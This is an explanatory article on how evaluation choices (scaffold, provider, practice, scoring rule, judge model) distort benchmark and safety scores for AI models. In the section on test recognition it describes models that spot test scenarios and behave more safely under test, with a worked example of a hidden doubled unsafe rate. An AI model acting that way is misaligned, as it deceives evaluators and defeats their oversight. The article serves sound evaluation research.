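
Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice an evaluator makes in setting up an agent benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, by up to 15. Both models are now old, and OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) attributes this to contamination, the presence of test material in models' training data. Epoch AI also says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, so the effect may be smaller for the best current agents.

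An evaluator can compare models by running them all in one standard scaffold, but that scaffold may suit some models better than others. Running each model in a leading product such as Claude Code is a better way to find out how much it can do, but the evaluator is then comparing products. An evaluator who keeps adjusting the scaffold for one model may also end up tuning the scaffold to the test.

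The provider is the company whose computers run the model. Many providers can host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that the choice of provider caused more variation in scores than anything else. In the most striking case from Epoch AI's charts, described in The Decoder's press report *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the Chinese model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on GPQA Diamond with some providers and below 40% with others. Some providers rejected requests that came too quickly, sent back empty or incomplete responses, or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. One provider never correctly received the instruction for how much reasoning gpt-oss should do, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels.

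Part of the gap arises because, in this experiment, Epoch AI counted a question as wrong if the provider still returned an error after three retries. In its regular evaluations, Epoch AI makes sure that almost no errors remain before it reports a score, and an evaluator who did the same would see a smaller gap. In a safety test, a faulty provider could instead make chatbot A look safer than it is, because an empty response contains nothing unsafe.

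### Whether a questionnaire measures stable values

Researchers sometimes use questionnaires to find out what models value, which assumes that a model has values stable enough to measure. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this assumption on five models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys for which they had answers from people in 15 countries. Then they varied whether the options ran from "very important" to "not at all important" or the reverse, and whether the model had to reply with a number or with words.

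Both details changed the answers without changing the meaning of the question. The layout often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore move a model's answers further than a typical country's answers lie from the international average.

The same instability appeared when Khan and colleagues looked for values in the models' decisions. They had models judge 600 pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as individualist against collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating had a large effect on the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks (0.77 on their measure) and almost none on attitudes to hierarchy (0.015). They also asked models to answer the survey as a person from a given country would. With a prompt from earlier research,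 the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from one another. A prompt that the researchers had optimized on part of the survey data reduced this ratio to 1.94, so the models' answers were still almost twice as far away.

In their last experiment, Khan and colleagues revisit a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. Mazeika and colleagues had made the model choose between two outcomes, such as saving people in one country or in another. Khan and colleagues compared a four-point scale, which also forces a choice, with a five-point scale that includes "no preference". GPT-4o again favored some of the 11 countries on the four-point scale, but it chose "no preference" every time on the five-point scale.

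This does not prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. A model that did would choose the neutral answer, but so would a model whose developers had trained it to avoid controversial statements. A forced choice may reveal a slight leaning that the neutral option hides, or it may create a preference where there was none. The experiment shows that the conclusion depends on the format, but not which format is right. Khan and colleagues also did not test the same layout changes on people, whose survey answers can shift with the wording.

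Khan and colleagues do not conclude that such questionnaires are worthless, and stable values may still be found in narrower areas or in newer models. But a claim about a model's values should rest on more than one version of the questionnaire. The answers should hold up when the options are reversed and when a neutral option is added, and ideally they should match what the model does when it has to make a decision. They also recommend that researchers register their design in advance, because when answers are this unstable, it is easy to find a version that gives the desired result.

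### Equal preparation

If the score is meant to reflect underlying ability, testing models as they are also assumes that they have had equal practice at the kind of task in the test. Practice is different from contamination. A developer breaks no rule by training a model on thousands of multiple-choice questions that aren't from the benchmark, but the model will have an advantage on any multiple-choice benchmark.

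Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this advantage in 56 models. They described accuracy, A, by the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

C is the amount of computation used in training, c is the point at which models start to do better than guessing, r is the accuracy of a guess, and ε is random error. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the average lead of newer models over older ones trained with the same amount of computation. It came to 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

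The researchers then trained all the models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K, and tested them again. The lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. To check their explanation, they gave the practice material to older models only. This produced a gap about as large as the original lead, which closed once every model had the extra training.

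They also changed the format of ARC and HellaSwag. In these tests, the model's answer is normally the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no lead in this format. When the researchers listed the options in the prompt and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models had a large lead. Since the questions were the same, the lead is much more likely to come from practice with the format than from memorized answers.

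The remedy is to train every model on the task before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the training and 88% after it. A single underlying factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before the training and 86% after it, so some apparent differences between kinds of ability may be differences in how much practice the models had had.

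The method has practical limits. Zhang and colleagues had to train 1,464 models, none with more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Many benchmarks come without training material, and some companies make it hard for outsiders to train their models.

The choice of training material also affects the score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained one model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on the mathematics benchmark MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Adopting the remedy therefore in effect makes the training material another run setting.

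Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs no separate collection of practice questions. The model practices on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without their answers, where it is rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. They compared a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with versions that had received further training in reasoning. Those versions led by an average of 27 points in published results, but the lead almost disappeared after the models practiced this way. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers, kept an advantage. When the models practiced on half of MATH500, they did about as well on the other half, which suggests that the gains don't depend on having practiced on the same questions used for the test.

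A more basic objection is that practice changes what the test measures. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method measures potential, which is useful for choosing a model to adapt, and that direct testing is still the right way to judge a model ready for use. People who talk to chatbot A get it with only the practice its developer gave it. If the evaluator trained both chatbots to refuse harmful requests before the test, this could remove the difference the test is meant to find.

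### When a model recognizes the test

Behavioral tests rest on the assumption that a model acts the same way during a test as it does in real use. Models can often tell the two apart, and some remark in their written reasoning that a scenario looks like a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes tests of whether models would sabotage research, warns that if a model recognizes a test and behaves differently as a result, the test result could fail to reflect its real behavior.

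The effect on a measured rate is easy to work out. Let q be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of unsafe answers in those cases, and r₀ its rate in the others. If r₁ and r₀ are the same under test and in use, then

measured rate − real rate = (q_test − q_use) × (r₁ − r₀)

Suppose chatbot A treats half of the evaluator's 100 prompts as likely tests and always answers those safely. Its 8 unsafe answers then all come from the other 50 prompts, a rate of 16%. If it never treats real users' prompts of the same kinds as likely tests, its real rate on them is also 16%, twice the measured 8%. Chatbot B, which has a measured rate of 12% and treats no prompts as likely tests, would then be safer. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model treats a scenario as fiction and behaves worse because nothing seems to be at stake.

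The equation also shows that suspicion of a test causes no bias if the model is equally suspicious in real use, even if suspicion changes its behavior. The AISI case study therefore separates two causes of suspicion. A task may be so unusual or important that a model would suspect a test even in real use. An artificial test environment, such as an implausible set of files, arouses suspicion only in the test. To tell these causes apart, the researchers collected records of models in deployment for comparison.

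Measuring q is difficult because a model may suspect a test without saying so. Comparing the runs in which it expresses suspicion with the rest is an unreliable way to estimate r₁ and r₀, because the prompts that look most like a test may also be the most provocative.

### Choose the settings and report the spread

No evaluator can try every combination of settings, but a small number of well-chosen runs will show whether a conclusion depends on them:

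1. Choose settings that fit the claim. For a claim about ordinary use, take the standing instructions, temperature, tools and provider that users get. For a claim about best performance, use the strongest scaffold available and raise the token budget until the score stops rising.
2. Pick the two or three settings most likely to change the result, and decide on their values before seeing any scores. For an agent, these are usually the scaffold and the budget; for an open model, the provider; for a questionnaire, the order of the options and whether one of them is neutral.
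3. Run both systems under every combination, and repeat one combination unchanged to see how far scores move by chance.
4. Report the result for each combination, along with the tokens spent and the number of failed requests.

For chatbots A and B, the evaluator might vary the standing instructions and the temperature. The counts of unsafe answers to the 100 prompts could look like this:

| Standing instructions | Temperature | A | B | B − A |
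|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own | Default | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Developer's own | 0 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| None | Default | 13 | 14 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 11 | 9 | −2 |

A gave between 6 and 13 unsafe answers, depending on the settings, and B gave between 9 and 14. The last column is more informative than these overlapping ranges because it compares the chatbots under the same settings. With the developers' instructions, A gives fewer unsafe answers at both temperatures. Without them, the differences are small, and which chatbot does better depends on the temperature. The evaluator can report that A did better on these prompts when each chatbot had its developer's instructions, but a company that plans to replace those instructions with its own would have to run the test again.

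## Choose a scoring rule: all-or-nothing or graded

So far, the evaluator has marked every response from chatbots A and B as 0 or 1, but could instead have graded each one, say from 0 for harmless to 10 for extremely dangerous. This choice matters most when people compare models of different sizes or release dates. Under an all-or-nothing rule, an ability that grew steadily can seem to appear all at once. A graded rule can hide a jump, or make an important difference look trivial. Much of what researchers know about these effects comes from a dispute that began in 2022 over whether large language models gain abilities suddenly.

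### How exact match turns steady progress into a jump

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p. Exact match requires all 10 to be right, so the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰ if errors are independent. A graded rule could instead count the wrong tokens, and the average count would be 10(1 − p).

| Probability that a token is right | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
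|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model averages two errors per ten-token answer instead of five, but exact match only reaches 0.11. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.95 removes another 1.5 errors and adds 49 percentage points to exact match. The slope of p¹⁰ is 10p⁹, so one more percentage point of per-token accuracy adds about 0.02 points to exact match when p is 0.5 and 6.3 points when p is 0.95. A small test exaggerates this effect. With 100 questions, the lowest possible score above zero is 1%, and a model with p = 0.5 would score zero about nine times out of ten.

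Longer answers also delay the rise. Suppose that −log p shrinks with model size N as (c/N)^α, where c and α are constants. The exact-match rate on an answer of k tokens is then exp(−k(c/N)^α). To do as well on k tokens as on one, a model must be k^(1/α) times larger, which is 100 times for 10 tokens and α = 0.5. The same factor appears in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026). Researchers who tested only smaller models might conclude that the models could not do the task.

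The exact-match column depends on the assumption that errors are independent. At p = 0.9, the average response has one wrong token. If a tenth of the responses contain all the errors, exact match is 0.9. If every response has exactly one error, it is 0. If errors are independent, it is 0.35. The count of wrong tokens doesn't need this assumption, but anyone who uses it as a score assumes that every token matters equally. If the correct sum is 4,215, a wrong first digit puts the answer off by at least 1,000 and a wrong last digit by less than ten, yet each counts as one error.

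*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether a model's error rate is constant across steps and its errors are independent. The researchers gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would have completed 86% of 15-turn tasks without a mistake, but it completed fewer than 50%. When the researchers planted wrong totals in earlier turns, models made more mistakes later, so one error made the next more likely. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected by the planted errors. For the others, raising first-step accuracy to the power of the number of steps overestimates how often they complete a task without a mistake.

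### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the curve for small models would not have predicted it. GPT-3 got almost nothing right on a set of arithmetic problems until it reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models of up to about 10 billion parameters scored at chance, while models of 70 to 280 billion did substantially better. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests on small models can't predict whether the next large one will have them.

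Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact match on long answers can disguise gradual progress. On six tasks, they found that small models were assigning more probability to the right answers while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation for jumps in scores, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

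### The argument that emergence is a mirage

A year later, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) derived predictions from this suspicion. It uses the same explanation as the table above, in which accuracy per token improves smoothly with model size and the bend in the score curve comes from the scoring rule. Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different explanation, because the score on each question jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable, however slowly the probabilities have been changing.

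They first rescored the GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Under exact match, ability appeared suddenly as models grew when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same responses by token edit distance (the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to reach the right answer), performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that the small models scored above chance even under exact match, at rates too low for a small test to detect.

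Next they looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that supplied many of the claimed examples of emergence. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Exact match and the multiple-choice rule accounted for over 92% of the cases in a list that people had compiled by hand. When they scored Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score instead of the multiple-choice rule, the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest).

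Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. Small networks that compress and rebuild pictures improved smoothly with size when scored by average error. The same networks seemed to gain the ability abruptly when a picture counted as rebuilt only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff.

The image experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself. The rescoring of GPT-3 makes it likely that this happened in arithmetic, but the GPT-3 family had only four models, too few to rule out a sudden change between one size and the next. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks used those two metrics. In an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, Schaeffer blamed the apparent abilities entirely on the choice of metric. The paper concludes more narrowly that some of the claimed emergent abilities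 are probably mirages and that language models may still have real ones.

### Thresholds that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of text. They plotted the models' scores against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text, rather than against size. On eight of twelve test sets, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese), models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to improve. For the two exams, the same threshold appeared when Du and colleagues used the probability of the correct option or the Brier score instead.

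Du and colleagues also found a flaw in using the Brier score as evidence of smooth progress. On a test where each of four options is right equally often, a model that always answers A with complete certainty gets an average Brier score of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, half as much, yet both models give the same probabilities for every question. Only a score below 0.75 shows that a model has learned something about the questions. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model beat this kind of baseline on the four BIG-Bench tasks for which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo published smooth Brier curves, though they had to guess how the earlier study had scaled its scores.

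In these experiments, performance climbs gradually after the threshold, so the curve bends rather than jumps. But someone who had seen only the flat part still could not have predicted the rise. Part of the bend on the exams may also come from models learning to answer multiple-choice questions at all. Training every model before testing would teach them that skill.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical counterexample: a retrieval task that a model cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric cannot give a shallower model this ability. However, the task is artificial and does not show how many of the cases from 2022 were of this kind.

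### Two clusters of outcomes

Most scaling curves show one training run for each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated each run with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting values and the order of its training data. They trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters with few runs in between, because some runs had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not.

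Variation between runs can explain a jump even if the scoring rule doesn't contribute to it. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success once most runs succeeded. A researcher with one run per size would probably see a jump, and the size at which it appeared would depend partly on luck.

Two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the model's loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, so exact match did not create the clusters either. They found the same pattern in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting its last layers and retraining it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one cluster of runs scored near 0% and the other 25% or more. The losses also formed two clusters, and according to a statistical test, a single cluster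 would produce so clear a split less than once in 1,000 times.

In that experiment, a model would score 25% by guessing, and the runs near zero had failed to produce a valid option. The gap between the two clusters therefore mainly reflects whether the model had learned the answer format, and less what it knew. Training large models from scratch hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so nobody knows how often the pattern occurs at that scale.

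### Jumps that a smooth score hides

A graded score can also make sudden changes look gradual. If a model learned 100 skills, each in a single day but on different days, its average score would rise by about one point a day and the curve would show no jump. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that this happens often. They developed a method for grouping training examples whose loss changes in similar ways, and found breakthroughs in arithmetic and English that the average loss had hidden.

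Splitting plain accuracy by sentence type is a simpler method that can also work. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) uses it to follow how models learn to match English verbs to their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The split revealed a series of small breakthroughs, roughly in order of how far the verb was from its subject. The study covers only one point of grammar, but any evaluator can plot groups of items separately before trusting the average.

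The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and inside models during training. Researchers don't yet know which jumps in behavior reflect a change in how a model works internally.

### Smooth, predictable and relevant

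The dispute treated three separate questions as one: whether the curve is smooth, whether anyone can predict where it goes next, and whether the vertical axis measures what people care about.

A smooth curve may still be unpredictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 18 (39%). On the rest, it worsened with scale, changed direction, improved suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to interpret. Even on the same commonsense test, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's, which used different models and a different number of answer options.

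In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the problem to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. They followed individual multiple-choice questions through each step from a model's raw probabilities to its accuracy. On a school science test, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of the questions. When they divided the probability of the right answer by the total for all the options, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high. Switching to the Brier score did not raise that share, and switching to accuracy lowered it further.

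Suppose that, as a model grows, the probability it gives the right option rises smoothly from 0.02 to 0.04, while the probability it gives one wrong option rises from 0.01 to 0.05. The model now chooses the wrong option, even though the right one has become more likely. The probability of the right option is the most predictable quantity, but in this case it is a poor guide to what users will see. Forecasting accuracy would also require forecasting the probability of each wrong option.

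The right scoring rule also depends on what the user needs. A 1,000-token program with one wrong token has a nearly perfect edit distance, but it may not run. For a user who can't repair it, exact match correctly describes the model's value, and a test of whether the program works is better still. If scores on such a measure jump, so does the model's usefulness to that user. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that the best metric may depend on human preferences, which could have thresholds of their own. A jump in working programs can therefore be real even when edit distance improves smoothly, though someone who had measured edit distance might have predicted it.

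A score with a maximum can also make important differences look small. Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point, but it increases the length of the longest task the model completes at least half the time from about 69 steps to about 693. These lengths come from a formula that Sinha and colleagues derive for constant, independent errors, ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the accuracy per step.

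*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) shows that this choice can reverse a conclusion about policy. The paper compares a leading developer, whose spending on computation grows exponentially, with one on a fixed budget that gains only from better chips and algorithms. It proves that the gap between the two eventually closes on any metric with a maximum, such as percentage correct. But if the metric is the number of nines in an AI system's reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%), the gap keeps growing, because in the paper's model that number rises in proportion to the logarithm of computation. The first result suggests that powerful abilities will spread to many developers, while the second suggests that a few rich companies will keep them to themselves.

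They apply the same reasoning to safety. A benchmark for misbehavior usually reports how often it occurs, but a more capable model may do more harm each time. If each new version of chatbot A gives unsafe answers half as often, but those answers are three times as harmful, its score improves with every version while the expected harm grows by half.

### Which rule to use

The choice should follow from what someone will do with the response. Each of the four common kinds of rule has its own assumptions and its own warning signs:

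| Scoring rule | When it fits | What it assumes | Sign that the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Only a fully correct answer is useful, as with a password or a final sum. | A near miss is worth no more than nonsense, and every correct answer has the same form. | People can use many of the "wrong" answers, or correct ones fail because of their wording. |
| Partial credit | Users can repair or build on incomplete work, or the aim is to track early progress. | The parts have the right weights, and credit for parts means progress toward the whole. | Partial scores rise, but the share of usable results does not. |
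| Probability of the correct answer | The aim is to forecast or to compare models that rarely succeed. | A higher probability makes the model more likely to give that answer. | Wrong options gain probability as fast as the right one, or the score is no better than that of a model that ignores the question. |
| Threshold on a graded score | A real decision has a cutoff, such as a legal limit. | Cases on the same side of the cutoff are alike for that decision. | Many scores lie close to the cutoff, or moving it slightly changes which system wins. |

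With exact match, the evaluator should read a sample of failures before interpreting a low score. If every model scores zero, the evaluator needs more items or a graded score, since models that really differ can all score zero out of 100. With partial credit, it helps to plot each model's partial score against its rate of complete success. If two models earn the same partial credit but one finishes twice as many tasks, the weights don't capture that difference.

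Using the probability of the correct answer as a score needs the most care with models that reason before they answer. That probability depends on the reasoning, so computing it from the question alone measures a situation that users never encounter. Sampling several complete responses and counting the correct ones is slower but closer to real use.

A claim that an ability has jumped is about both the model and the metric, so anyone making it should check whether the jump still appears under a second scoring rule. If the evaluator has kept the responses, rescoring them takes little work. Testing more items will show whether the weaker models' scores were really zero, and testing more model sizes near the jump will show how steep it is. Researchers who train their own models can also retrain the models on either side of the jump with new seeds.

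For chatbots A and B, the main danger is an arbitrary cutoff. Suppose the evaluator grades all 200 responses from 0 to 10 for how much harm they could do:

| Harm grade | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 or 6 | 14 | 3 |
| 0 to 4 | 78 | 85 |

If "unsafe" begins at 7, A has 8 unsafe answers and B has 12. If it begins at 5, A has 22 and B has 15, so B looks safer. Neither cutoff is statistically more correct. A company that wants to prevent serious injury has a reason to choose 7, and one that runs a service for children may have a reason to choose 5. An evaluator with no reason to prefer either cutoff should publish the whole table.

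## Choose who or what judges the responses

Once the scoring rule is settled, someone or something has to apply it to every response. For chatbots A and B, the evaluator could use a string-matching program that marks a response safe if it contains a fixed phrase, such as "I can't help with that". Human raters could mark each response by following written guidelines, or a language model could mark it when prompted with the guidelines and the response.

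String matching costs almost nothing and always gives the same response the same mark, but it misses refusals that don't use the expected wording. People handle unexpected responses better, but they are slow and expensive. Language models are cheap enough to judge every response, and researchers now use them widely, often without checking them. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of research on text generation in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as judge validated it against human judgment.

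Anyone who reports the judge's raw marks assumes that the judge is rarely wrong. Using those marks to compare two systems also assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often, and in the same direction, on both.

### How judge errors change the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that the judge marks unsafe. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it marks unsafe. If α is the true share of unsafe responses, the judge correctly flags TPR × α of all responses and wrongly flags FPR × (1 − α) of them. Together these make up the measured rate:

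measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

For example, the judge that flagged 8 of chatbot A's 20 unsafe responses and no safe ones had a TPR of 0.4 and an FPR of 0.

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. In their example, half of each system's responses are unsafe and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the systems score 0.46 and 0.60. These error rates would produce that result:

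| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| System 2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more of System 1's unsafe responses and wrongly flags more of System 2's safe ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of error together, so it cannot show this difference.

Judges make more errors on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had an unusual way of responding safely. A rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often marked these responses as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Judge errors also affect comparisons of jailbreaks, because some jailbreaks confuse a model into making up a useless answer, which common judges may count as a successful attack.

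Even a judge with the same error rates for every system distorts the scores. The formula is equivalent to FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, so the measured difference between two systems is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. The systems stay in the correct order as long as the TPR is higher than the FPR. Whether the judge overestimates or underestimates a system depends on the system's true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a judge with the error rates in the table's second row overestimates any true rate below 75% and underestimates any above it.

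Rare behavior therefore tends to look more common than it is. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's responses are unsafe and the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585

If 1% of responses are actually unsafe, the judge flags about 5.9% of all responses, and roughly 85% of those it flags are safe. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only to 5.4%.

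Raw agreement with human raters is a poor guide here, because a judge that marked everything safe would agree with careful raters on 99% of these responses. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 models as judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every model.

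### Correct for judge error

If the evaluator knows the two error rates, solving the formula for α gives the true rate:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In the rare-behavior example, it gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.01, the correct answer. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method requires the TPR to exceed the FPR, so the judge must do better than guessing.

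The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from responses that people have labeled. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. On 164 hand-labeled pairs, the judge recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then used these rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, and stated their assumption that the rates were the same throughout.

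Errors in the estimated rates carry over into the corrected score. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here p is the measured rate, n is the number of responses the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe responses that people labeled. The correction becomes unstable in two situations:

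- The judge is barely better than guessing. If TPR − FPR is 0.1, the division multiplies the variance by 100.
- The behavior is rare. If the evaluator in the example estimated the FPR as 0.04 instead of 0.05, the corrected rate would be 2.2% instead of 1%. An estimate of 0.06 would make it negative.

When a behavior is rare, the judge can be useless for estimating its rate. To estimate the 1% rate in the example to within half a percentage point, the evaluator would need about 10,000 hand-labeled safe responses, no matter how many responses the judge marked. Without the judge, about 1,600 hand-labeled responses would give the same precision. The judge could still help find unsafe responses for people to read.

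To save labeling, an evaluator might estimate the error rates once and use them for every system. Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays valid even if the labeled sample contains a different share of correct responses from the test, whereas some rival methods become biased. But this holds only if the judge's errors depend on nothing except whether a response is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they also depend on which model wrote it. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were as follows:

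| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's raw marks ranked the wrong model higher, and applying the same correction to both models more than doubled the error. The judge's true positive rate minus its false positive rate was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's, so even correcting each model separately gave an interval too wide to be useful.

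PPI++ was the only method to get the direction right, though it overstated the lead. It starts from the average human mark on a labeled sample of one model's responses. It then adjusts this average by a fraction of the difference between the judge's average on the full test and the judge's average on the sample. The fraction is smaller when the judge is worse, so with a useless judge the method uses only the human labels.

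Fiedler recommends checking whether TPR − FPR is high enough for each model and similar across models, but passing this check does not guarantee an accurate comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other, and the judge's error rates for them did not differ significantly. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

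### Accurate judges can err in opposite directions

Newer models are often much better judges than this. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. Each judge saw the question, the answer and the correct solution. Across 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort, accuracy ranged from 92.7% to 98.3% and averaged 96.5%.

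The remaining errors were systematic. On 124 answers where at least 90% but not all of the combinations agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong answer marked correct, while every error by GPT-5.5 was a correct answer marked wrong. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favored answers from its own model family. More detailed instructions made judges stricter, and the share of errors that were too lenient fell from 81.3% to 52.4%. Reducing the reasoning effort made almost no difference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff derived most of the correct verdicts from agreement among the judges themselves, so an error that nearly all of them shared would not show up.

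Judging is relatively easy when there is a solution to compare against. The design of the rating scale mattered more when the same models rated how toxic sentences were. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated sentences as more toxic than people did, by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a seven-point scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the models treated the zero in the middle as "neutral". Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from human ratings by about 35%.

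### The Arena-Hard study

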